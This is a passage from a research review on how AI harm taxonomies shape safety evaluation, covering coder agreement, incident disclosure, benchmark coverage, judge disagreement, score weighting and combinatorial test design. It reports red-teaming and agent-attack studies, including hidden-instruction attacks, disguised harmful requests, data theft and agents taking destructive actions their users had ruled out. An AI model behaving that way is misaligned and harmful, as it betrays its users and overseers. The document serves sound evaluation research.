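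Labelling every item under both taxonomies avoids most of these problems but takes more work. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that people need to reconcile competing definitions of an incident, because legal duties depend on them, but can use several taxonomies side by side. The AI Incident Database already hosts the CSET and MIT taxonomies, among others, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

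### Whether two coders would choose the same category

None of this labelling is worth much if the result depends on who does it. The simplest check is to have two people code the same items and count how often they agree. But if a category is rare, two people can agree almost all the time just by rarely using it. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the category. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

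In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators sorted 300 records of how organisations and authorities responded to AI incidents. Both used the category "conflict of interest protections" for one record. The first annotator alone used it for two more, the second alone for seven, and neither used it for the remaining 290.

1. They agreed on 291 of 300 records, so *p*ₒ is 0.970.
2. The first annotator used the category for 1% of records and the second for 2.7%. By chance, both would use it for about 0.03% of records and neither would use it for about 96.4%, so *p*ₑ is about 0.964.
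3. κ is therefore (0.970 − 0.964) / (1 − 0.964), or about 0.17.

The same annotators agreed on 97.3% of records for court and police interventions, nearly the same share. But κ was 0.91, because they both used that category for 50 records and disagreed about only eight.

A low κ doesn't always mean the coders did badly. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), κ fell to zero on some tasks because one annotator gave every item the same label, even though raw agreement was high. Researchers should report both κ and raw agreement.

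Krippendorff's alpha (α) is a similar measure that also works with more than two coders. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only when it is above 0.80, and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80.

Few published figures directly concern the six taxonomies. Allmendinger and colleagues measured agreement on MIT's subdomains and Weidinger's layers. Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on categories they adapted from Shelby's and Weidinger's work to classify 1,331 incidents involving children. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which presents a taxonomy of AI security incidents, provides another comparison.

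| What the coders assigned | Coders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MIT subdomain | Two language models | κ 0.88–0.90 |
| Weidinger's layer | The same two models | κ 0.73–0.80 |
| Harm to children | Two researchers, 150 incidents | α 0.73 |
| Main failure behind that harm | The same two researchers | α 0.67 |
| AI security incident labels | Three researchers, 5 incidents | 0.65–0.78 |

Agreement on the MIT subdomains is high, but both coders were Claude models from Anthropic and may share mistakes. The larger model also agreed closely with a human coder on 100 incidents, with a κ of 0.92 across all the labels. This makes shared mistakes less of a concern, though the comparison involved only one person. Language models can be at least as consistent as people at this work. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people judging whether chatbot incidents matched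 a description reached an average κ of 0.68 with one another and 0.81 with a language model, though the study tested only one model, once.

The high agreement is also partly due to the codebook. Allmendinger and colleagues wrote an ordered set of rules for close calls, such as coding harm to specific victims as fraud and manipulation, and harm to public opinion as disinformation. A second team using different rules could have equally high agreement among its members but code the same incidents differently.

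In both of the larger studies, coders agreed more about the type of harm than about where or how it arose. This is only modest evidence against classifying by pathway, because the coders in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* disagreed most about harm. That may be because two of the three had much less background in the subject.

There is less evidence for the other taxonomies. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement among people using CSET's taxonomy but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. Abercrombie and colleagues collected more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents, calculated α for each incident, and used low scores to find unclear definitions, but all the annotators belonged to the group that wrote the taxonomy. Khan and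 Prithula tested whether HARM66+ has a category for every harm in recorded incidents and the plots of 16 works of science fiction, but these tests don't measure whether two people would choose the same category.

### Comparing the taxonomies of safety benchmarks

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) groups the risks tested by these benchmarks into ten categories. It rates their coverage of unsafe tool use as high, and their coverage of both direct misuse and instructions hidden in outside material as moderate.

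The paper also classifies benchmarks by how they test, using six further axes, because a list of risks isn't enough to explain why benchmarks give contradictory results for the same models. Two benchmarks may rank models differently because they cover different risks, test in different ways, or both.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recorded whether each one based its definitions, and any severity levels, on an outside framework such as a law or policy. A shared basis should make it easier to map one benchmark's harm categories onto another's, but it doesn't guarantee comparable scores. The five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied had such a basis and still differed widely in which responses they classed as unsafe.

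Comparing published benchmarks can't isolate the effect of their categories. To isolate it, researchers would have to use the same models, test format and rule for failure, and change only the taxonomy that the test writers work from.

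## Whether the choice of taxonomy changes the failures found

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether the choice of taxonomy changes the failures found. But a taxonomy can affect which items get written, which responses count as failures, and how much weight each category gets, and there is decent evidence on each of these effects. New items can expose unknown failures, and a new grading rule can identify failures that had gone unnoticed in existing responses, but new weights can only change the score.

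### The same incidents in 24 categories, in seven and in one

The clearest evidence that categories change a count comes from company filings. Allmendinger and colleagues studied whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems caused. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires companies to describe the risks that matter to investors. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from at least one company involved, both before and after the event. They called an incident "missed" if no company involved disclosed that type of risk, either beforehand or in its next filing.

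In the main analysis, the researchers sorted incidents and filings into the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. They then repeated the match with MIT's seven broader domains, and again with a single category for any AI harm.

| Categories used for the match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 subdomains | 950 (50%) | 33% | 98% |
| 7 domains | 804 (42%) | 33% | 58% |
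| Any AI harm | 485 (26%) | 20% | 33% |

The incidents and filings are the same in every row. A broad category is easier to match than a narrow one, so the total was bound to fall, but the drop varied widely by type of harm. Going from 24 categories to seven cut the missed share of social system harms by 40 percentage points and did not change the missed share of system failures.

The results differ because one domain can contain subdomains that companies disclose at very different rates. MIT puts pollution of the information ecosystem in the same domain as false or misleading information. Companies quite often warn that their chatbots may get things wrong, but almost never that their systems may damage a country's news media. With seven domains, the warning about mistakes counts as disclosure of both. With 24 subdomains, the missed incidents include Google's ranking change, which made Turkish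 news outlets lose most of their traffic. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that the 24 subdomains are the coarsest level that separates such harms.

An evaluator could make the same mistake by reporting that a benchmark covers "misinformation" when every prompt in the category is about factual errors. But the study examined disclosure and involved no model testing. The companies had also written their filings before the researchers chose any categories, whereas test writers start with the categories. The study therefore shows how a coarse list can hide a gap, but not whether a finer list would have led anyone to fill it.

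### Which test items get written

Early benchmarks covered some harms much more than others, and their makers may not have noticed. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to sort the prompts of ten earlier safety datasets into 44 topics. Fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes had many prompts, while self-harm had about a third as many as fraud. Some datasets had a broad category such as "illegal activities", which a writer could fill with fraud prompts without including any about crimes against animals.

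The team built its own benchmark of 440 prompts, ten for each topic. The older datasets had too few usable prompts for many topics, so the researchers had to write new ones. Only 26 of the 440 are identical to an earlier prompt, though some of the others are reworded versions of old ones. This is reasonable evidence that a finer list leads people to write prompts they would otherwise have skipped. Some of the added topics also revealed differences between models that looked alike on other topics. For example, most models answered requests for legal advice, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused. Whether answering is a failure depends on the policy of whoever runs the test.

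A taxonomy could change the failures found by changing which test examples people or models write. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a safety classifier trained on synthetic data, explains that a language model given a coarse instruction tends to produce a few typical examples, and that subcategories make it cover more of each harm. Human writers probably do something similar. The paper also warns that finer taxonomies bring risks, including inconsistent boundaries between categories.

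Later counts still find large gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) mapped the questions in existing benchmarks to the systemic risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

| Risk | Share of benchmark questions |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 0.4% |

The 88.2% figure depends as much on the mapping as on the benchmarks. Nearly all of it consists of questions about hallucination and bias, which the researchers treated as components of manipulation. A taxonomy with separate categories for factual errors and discrimination would divide that figure, and manipulation in the ordinary sense might have very little coverage. The small shares are harder to attribute to the mapping. Only 844 questions concerned loss of control, though a few good tests of that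 risk may be more useful than thousands of multiple-choice questions.

Benchmarks for AI agents have since filled some of these gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* counts 40 benchmarks, six of which focus mainly on autonomy and control. None of the 40 focuses mainly on robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a request. None tests what happens when an agent's software condenses a long history to save space and drops an instruction such as "confirm before acting". This has already happened in real use, and the agents then took destructive actions their users had ruled out.

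Lists of malicious requests are unlikely to produce a test for this, because nobody involved is malicious. They probably miss many failures of AI agents for the same reason. In OpenAgentSafety, one of the 40 benchmarks, harmless requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of the tasks where unsafe behaviour was possible.

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed state which risks they leave out. Evaluators can also get around a list's limits by searching for risks without one, but the reviewers found only two benchmarks that had revealed kinds of risk nobody had anticipated.

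### Red-teaming with different instructions

Red-teamers are testers who try to make an AI system misbehave. Their instructions often come from a list of harms, though the list might matter less to them than to people writing a fixed set of prompts, because red-teamers can adapt as they go. *STAR* (2024) generated each red-teamer's instructions by filling a template with different values, such as a rule to break and a demographic group to target, to spread the attempts evenly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the instructions and the make-up of the team can significantly affect the results, including which risks the exercise covers.

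*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. The study took five sets of those instructions from real exercises by organisations such as Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to name one of three types of harm from the taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues, at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The broadest versions named only the type, the next named a subtype, and the narrowest added one specific harm. An automated attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and used them on five models, and another model judged whether each attack had worked. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

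| Type of harm named | Type only | Subtype | Subtype and one specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded. More detail made attacks on two of the three harms less successful, so a finer taxonomy may not always find more failures. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers a well-guarded model's refusals, while a vague instruction can avoid them. But each narrow version depended on a single specific harm, so a different example might have changed the last column.

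Changing the type of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. The researchers conclude that coverage depends mostly on what the designers of an exercise decide, and that finding few harms of a given type is evidence about the instructions as well as the model. The patterns held when the researchers repeated the study with a stronger model as the attacker.

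Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). A clear definition may help a grader but hinder an attacker, perhaps because it reminds the model what to refuse. This part of the evidence is weaker because the instructions with definitions also differed from the others in other ways.

The study takes all its categories from one taxonomy, which sorts harms by type of damage, so it leaves open whether a taxonomy built differently would reveal different failures. It also measures how often attacks succeed, not how many different failures they reveal, so an attacker that exploited one weakness a hundred times would score very well.

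### What graders count as a failure

Suppose a chatbot gives a user detailed legal advice and then suggests seeing a lawyer. AILuminate's graders would normally pass that response because it includes a disclaimer. SORRY-Bench, by Xie and colleagues, also covers legal advice but would fail the response, because it counts any substantial help with the request as compliance, even with warnings.

Safety classifiers show the same problem on a larger scale. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that labels prompts safe, controversial or unsafe. A developer can run it in strict mode, which treats controversial prompts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe. The report compares both modes with the labels in existing datasets using F1, a score out of 100 that rewards catching unsafe prompts and penalises flagging safe ones. On a dataset called Aegis, the largest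 version of the classifier scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The classifier gives each prompt the same initial label in both modes, so the people who labelled the two datasets most likely used different thresholds for calling a prompt unsafe.

Clear cases cause less disagreement. *CourtGuard* (2026) checked samples from several benchmarks against a policy based on those of MLCommons and OpenAI, and changed labels that contradicted it. It found little ambiguity in one dataset made up mostly of explicit requests for help with wrongdoing. Khan and Hadfield-Menell likewise found that the scorers in their crossed experiment disagreed most about borderline prompts, such as a question about how data breaches expose private information. Some scorers count any substantial explanation as a failure,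 while others count only responses with usable steps.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two widely used judges and found that the one with the stricter definition of a successful attack reported fewer successes, as expected, but that the size of the gap varied with the model and the attack. Because the gap was not the same for every model, the choice of judge could change which model appeared safer.

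Such changes mostly affect models with similar safety scores. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, one model stayed among the three safest of 13 under every combination of prompts and scorer they compared, while a model adapted for finance moved across nine places. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across twelve differently worded sets of instructions for a judge. The safest and least safe of six models kept their places, while those in the middle sometimes swapped. These changes matter more to a buyer choosing between two safe models than to a regulator looking for a very unsafe one.

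The harm category also matters. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models separately for each harm and checked whether different benchmarks gave similar rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Category | Average correlation between benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 |
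| Political campaigning | 0.37 |
| Privacy | 0.29 |

Two benchmarks that both report a privacy score may be measuring different things. Their prompts and scorers both differ, so this comparison doesn't show which is responsible. Elsewhere in their study, Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that swapping the scorer changed a model's unsafe rate more than swapping the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). This held for eight of the 13 models, and they call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small. It probably also understates how much a new taxonomy could change the prompts, because the five benchmarks drew on similar company policies and none of them sorted harms by pathway or phase.

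Giving a grader a new taxonomy may not be enough to change what it counts as harmful. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky using Llama 4, a general-purpose model, and Llama Guard, the safety classifier from the same family. Llama Guard often missed insults and nudity that the policy explicitly covered and that Llama 4 flagged, seemingly because it still applied the definition of harm it was trained on.

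Commercial filters also have different built-in categories. *Lost in Localization* (2025) matched the categories of several filters to its own taxonomy. In that mapping, Microsoft's and OpenAI's filters have a category for self-harm, but Amazon's and Google's don't. A filter may also perform poorly on a category it does cover. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), safety classifiers averaged an F1 score of 0.715 (out of 1) for hate speech under Instagram's rules and 0.273 for people misrepresenting their identity. If an evaluator adds a category for impersonation and grades it with one of these classifiers, the test may find few failures because the classifier misses them.

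### How averaging can reverse a ranking

Suppose an evaluator compares two models on direct requests for harmful material and on long conversations with distressed users. The numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests failed | 2% | 8% |
| Long conversations failed | 20% | 8% |
| Overall, if 90% of items are harmful requests | 3.8% | 8% |
| Overall, with equal weights | 11% | 8% |

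Model A fails less than half as often as model B on the first average but more often on the second. The two models tie when harmful requests make up two-thirds of the weight.

A taxonomy can set how much each kind of harm counts toward a safety score without anyone discussing it. If it has nine categories for harmful requests and one for distressed users, and every category gets the same number of items, harmful requests make up 90% of the score. If it first divides users into malicious and vulnerable, each group may get 50%. The number of categories can therefore change which model ranks as safer, unless the evaluator bases the weights on something outside the taxonomy, such as how often each situation occurs in real use.

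Equal weights are common. *RePolicy* (2026), which presents a safeguard for AI agents, averages its results over six benchmarks that range from 289 to 2,653 examples. Each benchmark makes up a sixth of the average, so an example in the smallest counts about nine times as much as one in the largest.

Evidence from other fields suggests that the choice of taxonomy often matters little. *GENEB* (2026) ranked 40 models of genetic data on 100 tasks, first weighting every task equally and then every category equally. The two rankings correlated at 0.988. In *TasteBench* (2026), which tests predictions about how food products taste, rankings of twelve models before and after the same kind of change correlated at 0.881, and the best model stayed first.

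Reweighting the categories doesn't change the rankings when the same models do well in every category. Safety tests of AI agents don't appear to meet that condition. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found that the rankings agreed no better than chance (0.10 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). Ten of the twelve models scored zero on one benchmark, so its ranking could hardly have agreed with the others, but there were also some striking reversals among the other three.

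GPT-5.4, for instance, fully completed 4% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, which tests whether an AI agent will do what a malicious user asks. In AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads, the attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded every time. Grok 4.20 completed 74% of the harmful tasks, and 40% of the hidden-instruction attacks on it succeeded. If the two tests are weighted equally, GPT-5.4 has the lower failure rate, 52% against 57%. If AgentDojo gets 60% of the weight, GPT-5.4 has the higher failure rate, about 62% against 54%. The researchers didn't combine the scores in this way, and deliberately avoided a single overall ranking, but their figures show that models like A and B are plausible.

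Publishing results by category would show that model A fails in one in five long conversations, as long as the taxonomy has a category for distressed users.

### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether a taxonomy changes which failures people find, researchers would have to assign taxonomies at random.

1. Choose one model and keep its version, settings and surrounding software fixed.
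2. Recruit 40 teams with similar experience and assign ten at random to each of four conditions: a list of topics, a list of pathways to harm, a matrix of phases and factors, and no taxonomy at all.
3. Give every team the same hours, money and access, and let each decide how to spend them. A team that chooses long conversations will get through fewer of them.
4. Pool the results, remove anything that identifies the condition, and have graders judge them by one rule for failure and one scale of severity, both written in advance.
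5. Merge duplicates, then compare how many distinct failures the teams found in each condition, how severe they were, and which of them no other condition found.

The teams without a taxonomy provide a comparison that the reviews of the Haddon matrix in sports medicine and emergency care lacked. If those teams do as well as the teams with a taxonomy, experienced testers may not need one. The analysis should treat each team as one observation, since a hundred prompts from the same two people are likely to resemble each other.

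The findings of Feffer and colleagues also suggest giving both groups instructions of similar length, with similar use of examples. Short and long instructions led to more successful attacks than medium-length ones, and instructions with examples led to more than those without. If the matrix came with three pages of worked examples and the topic list with a single page of headings, the researchers might mistake the effect of the examples for the effect of the matrix.

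Neutral grading is difficult. A grading rule borrowed from AILuminate would favour teams with a topic list, because it was written for the failures those teams look for. Each condition also has its own labels, and translating between them would introduce errors. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) faced this problem when merging nine safety datasets, and used three language models to relabel everything under one taxonomy instead of converting the old labels.

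The rule for deciding which failures are duplicates also classifies them, so it can change the count. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for two painkillers, reviewers who merge failures by topic would count one failure, while reviewers who merge by cause might count two if one error came from the chatbot's arithmetic and the other from a false web page. Researchers could report the comparison under both a broad rule and a narrow one, much as Allmendinger and colleagues did with their three levels of detail.

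If teams using the matrix regularly found severe failures that teams using topics missed, the case for borrowing the matrix would be much stronger. If results varied more among teams using the same taxonomy than between the two taxonomies, evaluators would do better to spend their money on more teams than on a new taxonomy.

### Estimating how many failures nobody found

Comparing the teams shows which found more failures, but not how many they all missed. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population, including the animals they never catch. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have long used this method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating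 each inspector's findings as a catch.

Suppose one team finds 60 failures in a model, a second finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The first team had found 20 of the second team's 50, or 40%. If the second team's failures are a fair sample of all the failures there are, the first team found about 40% of the total, and 60 is 40% of 150. The general formula is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each team found, *m* is the number they share and *N* is the estimated total. The two teams found 90 different failures between them, so about 60 would remain. A common correction for small samples, the Chapman estimate, adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives 147.

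The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find, but evaluators can't count on either. If both teams start with the same well-known jailbreaks, they will find more of the same failures. With 40 in common instead of 20, the estimated total drops to 75. The teams have already found 70 different failures, so the estimate implies that only five remain, but they may have missed just as many as before.

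Shared blind spots are worse because they don't change the estimate. Suppose the model has another 100 failures that appear only in conversations lasting several weeks, and neither team's taxonomy suggests testing for that long. The teams still find 60 and 50 failures, with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 150, but the true total is 250. Two teams using the same list of topics would be especially likely to make this mistake, and the substantial overlap between their findings would make them more confident.

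The estimate can also be too high. If one taxonomy leads its team to focus on malicious users and another leads its team to focus on distressed ones, the teams may find only five failures in common, and the estimate rises to 600. In the proposed experiment, estimates from teams with the same taxonomy would therefore tend to be too low, and estimates from teams with different taxonomies could be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes both kinds of error in counts of links between mathematical results, where an author who cites a result by its label doesn't need to cite it by name as well.

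With many teams, researchers can use a more cautious estimate of the total number of failures. *STADS* (2018), which treats the search for software bugs like the search for new species, describes one called Chao2. It adds *Q*₁²/(2*Q*₂) to the number of different failures found, where *Q*₁ is the number found by exactly one team and *Q*₂ the number found by exactly two. If 20 teams find 120 failures, 40 of them found by only one team and 20 by exactly two, the estimate is 120 + 1,600/40, or 160. Statisticians treat this as a lower bound, which is appropriate here because failures that no team could have found never appear in the data.

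Researchers are starting to use these methods on AI systems. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for estimating what AI agents did from several incomplete logs, and tests them on synthetic data, where the right answer is known. The taxonomy experiment could also use known answers if a separate group trained failures into the model before the teams started. Some of these failures could appear only after a long conversation or after a simulated user has already come to harm. The researchers would then know which of the planted failures each taxonomy had led people to find, though the group planting them would need its own list of failures to work from.

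## Using several axes and choosing which combinations to test

Until somebody runs that experiment, evaluators don't have to bet on one taxonomy. They can label every test by topic, pathway, phase and type of user, then sort the results by whichever label answers the question they have. Four tests of the painkiller chatbot might look like this, with pathways taken from Hoffmann's six mechanisms:

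| Test | Topic | Pathway | Phase | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent asks for a two-year-old's dose | Medical advice | AI failure | Before the overdose | Ordinary |
| The same question, with a false dosage table planted on a website | Medical advice | Attack | Before the overdose | Ordinary |
| A parent writes that the child is vomiting | Medical advice | AI failure | After the overdose | Distressed |
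| Someone asks what dose would hurt a relative | Violent crime | Misuse | Before the overdose | Malicious |

A score for medical advice combines the first three tests. If the chatbot fails only the second, the developer can see from the pathway label that its handling of web pages needs work. Someone interested in the aftermath of accidents can select the third. None of these uses requires new tests, just as injury statisticians could count the same deaths in new ways once they coded cause and intent separately.

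The type of user needs a label because the same reply can do more damage to some people than to others. Jiao and colleagues point out that a child is more likely than an adult to follow unsafe advice from a system presented as a tutor or expert. But the user isn't always the person who gets hurt. They describe a case in Almendralejo, Spain, in which students used an app to make fake nude images of girls at their school, and the girls had never used the app. An evaluator testing an image generator would want a fifth label for the person harmed.

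### How reliable the extra labels are

*ATBench*, which labels unsafe runs by AI agents on three axes, offers some evidence about the quality of such labels. Three graduate students independently labelled 50 runs. On average, they matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for the source of risk and for the resulting harm, but only 67.3% of the time for how the agent failed. If mistakes on the three axes were independent, a typical student would match all three labels for about 48% of runs.

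Labels can be wrong even when evaluators choose them before writing the test. The software that generated the ATBench runs started from a planned source, failure and harm, but reviewers corrected at least one label on 129 of the roughly 500 unsafe runs. They changed the safe or unsafe verdict on only five of 1,000 runs. The overall failure rate is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by source, failure and harm.

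New products also create hazards that no existing category describes well. *AgentDoG 1.5* therefore keeps the three axes fixed and changes the categories within them. For AI agents that write code, it adds a category for destructive changes to a project's files. The paper argues that results stay comparable at the level of the axes, but this is only loosely true, because two benchmarks can both have an axis for the source of risk and test quite different sources. A gap between their scores may come from the difference in categories.

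### Crossing harmful outcomes with attack strategies

A second axis can reveal weaknesses that would be spread across many categories in a single list. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,653 tasks for AI agents that operate a computer through its files, command line and browser. One axis covers ten harmful outcomes, such as data theft, and the other covers ten ways to disguise a harmful request, such as splitting it into ordinary-looking steps or presenting it as maintenance. The researchers ran the tasks in isolated environments, and a language model judged whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

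These are the success rates of the attacks for six of the ten outcomes and two of the AI agents:

| Harmful outcome | Qwen3-Coder in Claude Code | Qwen2.5-Coder in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Using up computing resources | 84% | 71% |
| Running arbitrary commands | 78% | 40% |
| Stealing data | 77% | 55% |
| Setting up lasting unauthorised access | 75% | 67% |
| Breaking an organisation's rules | 65% | 86% |
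| Extracting hidden instructions | 61% | 72% |
| All ten outcomes | 74% | 64% |

The outcomes hardest to obtain from the first AI agent were among the easiest to obtain from the second, so a developer can't assume that its product is weak in the same categories as another product.

The second axis, attack strategy, revealed a specific weakness in OpenClaw. Attacks hidden in the routine process of building software succeeded 70% of the time on average, well above the other strategies. In Claude Code, the averages for all ten strategies fell between 38% and 54%. With outcome labels alone, OpenClaw's developers would have seen moderate failures in every category and might not have noticed that one strategy succeeded much more often than the rest.

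Neither axis covers the software around the model, which greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. Attacks on Kimi-K2 succeeded 25% of the time in Claude Code and 71% in OpenClaw, while attacks on Kimi-K2.5 succeeded 78% and 50% of the time. Which model is safer therefore depends on the software, much as the ranking of two models in the previous section depended on the weights. Most of the models tested were open ones that newer systems have since overtaken, but the lesson about labels doesn't depend on the exact rates.

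Crossing the axes also leaves few tasks in each cell. With 100 cells, the average is about 27 tasks, and some cells have fewer because Feng and colleagues preferred realistic tasks to equal numbers. If about half of 27 attacks succeed, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points. An evaluator can use a cell that small to decide what to investigate next, but not to tell which of two similar models is better.

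All the tasks in AgentHazard involve an attacker or a harmful request, so adding attack strategies would not make it test an AI agent's unprovoked mistakes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses incident records to find such gaps. Its registry contains 487 reported events involving AI agents, including 92 failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which had real consequences for someone. The paper then applies the same labels to the 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark of hidden instructions. An attacker triggers every case, and the cases cover three of the registry's twelve "surfaces", the parts of a system where trouble can enter.

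### From 864 combinations to 72

Testing every combination soon takes a lot of work. AILuminate's 12 topics, Hoffmann's six pathways, three phases and four types of user (say ordinary, distressed, young and malicious) make 12 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 864 combinations. Ten tests for each would make 8,640, and many of the combinations need long conversations instead of single prompts.

Software testers have long had the same problem. Suppose a program has to run on two operating systems, two kinds of processor and two network protocols, which makes eight combinations. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) show that four tests are enough to include every pair of values. In this table, each entry under a processor is one test and names the protocol to use:

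| Operating system | Intel processor | AMD processor |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | IPv4 | IPv6 |
| Linux | IPv6 | IPv4 |

Windows and Linux each appear with both processors and both protocols, and each processor appears with both protocols. If the program crashes whenever it runs on Linux with IPv6, the test that combines Linux, IPv6 and an Intel processor will catch it. This method is called pairwise testing.

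For the four axes of the chatbot evaluation, the smallest possible number is 72. Twelve topics and six pathways make 72 pairs, and each combination contains only one of them, so fewer combinations would leave some pairs out. A simple rule shows that 72 are also enough:

1. Number the topics 1 to 12 and the pathways 1 to 6, and list all 72 pairs.
2. For each pair, add the two numbers.
3. Divide the sum by 3 and use the remainder (0, 1 or 2) to choose the phase.
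4. Divide the same sum by 4 and use the remainder (0, 1, 2 or 3) to choose the type of user.

Each topic is paired with all six pathways, which gives six consecutive sums. Six consecutive numbers leave every possible remainder when divided by 3 or by 4, so each topic appears with every phase and every user type. Each pathway does too, because it is paired with all 12 topics and so has 12 consecutive sums. Those 12 sums also produce all 12 combinations of phase and user type. All 210 pairs of values therefore appear at least once in just 72 of the original 864 cells.

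Some pairs make no sense, such as misuse of the chatbot by an ordinary user with no harmful purpose. The evaluator has to drop these pairs and rearrange the others, which may take a few more combinations.

Each combination also needs more than one test, because a chatbot may answer the same question well one time and badly the next. If it fails 10% of the time on some combination, one test has a 10% chance of revealing the failure, and ten tests have about a 65% chance. Ten tests for each of the 72 combinations is 720 tests, which a small team could manage if most of them were short.

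Safety researchers have begun to use this idea. Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, generate prompts by crossing 14 topics with six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, for a total of 420 combinations. They suggest pairwise or three-way selection when the number grows too large, for instance if someone adds language as another axis. Their tool found nearly twice as many unsafe responses as an existing fixed set of prompts of the same size. But it also searched recent news for material and learned from prompts that had already worked, so the improvement can't be attributed to the crossing alone.

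### Failures that need three conditions

Pairwise testing can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. Suppose the chatbot normally ignores false web pages about medicines, but trusts them when a parent asks how to treat an overdose that has already happened. In the set of 72, medical advice and attack appear together only once, so they are tested in only one phase. If that phase is before the overdose, the evaluator never tests how the chatbot handles a false page after one.

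The 72 combinations include 288 of the 720 possible sets of three values, or 40%. To include all 720 sets, the evaluator would need 288 combinations, four times as many as it takes to include every pair but only a third of all 864 possible combinations.

Whether testing three-way combinations is worth the money depends on how often failures occur only when three conditions are present together. In one web server that Kuhn and colleagues discuss, about 40% of failures involved a single value and another 30% involved a pair of values. Including three-way combinations brought the share of failures explained to almost 90%. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes a similar pattern across many kinds of software and recommends testing combinations of four to six values for very strong assurance.

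Chatbots may not follow the pattern, as their worst failures may require more conditions. Jiao and colleagues describe how weak age checks, persuasive design and the lack of a crisis procedure can jointly produce severe harm to a child. An evaluator who tested these conditions two at a time might find nothing alarming. A sensible compromise is to cover every pair of conditions once, then test three or four together in the cells that matter most.

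### Counting harm against use

The number of past incidents is an imperfect guide to which combinations matter most, because it can rise with use even if the system becomes safer. For example, if a chatbot's incidents doubled in a year while its use quadrupled, incidents per use would have halved.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million |
| Incidents | 100 | 200 |
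| Incidents per million conversations | 10 | 5 |

The rate, which is harm divided by exposure, has halved. Someone deciding whether to use the chatbot should care about the rate, but whoever allocates a testing budget also has to care about the total, because twice as many people are getting hurt.

Even the rate could mislead, because nobody sees every incident. The number of reports is the product of exposure, the rate of harm and the share of harms reported. If journalists lost interest and that share halved, the same table would be consistent with a chatbot just as dangerous as before.

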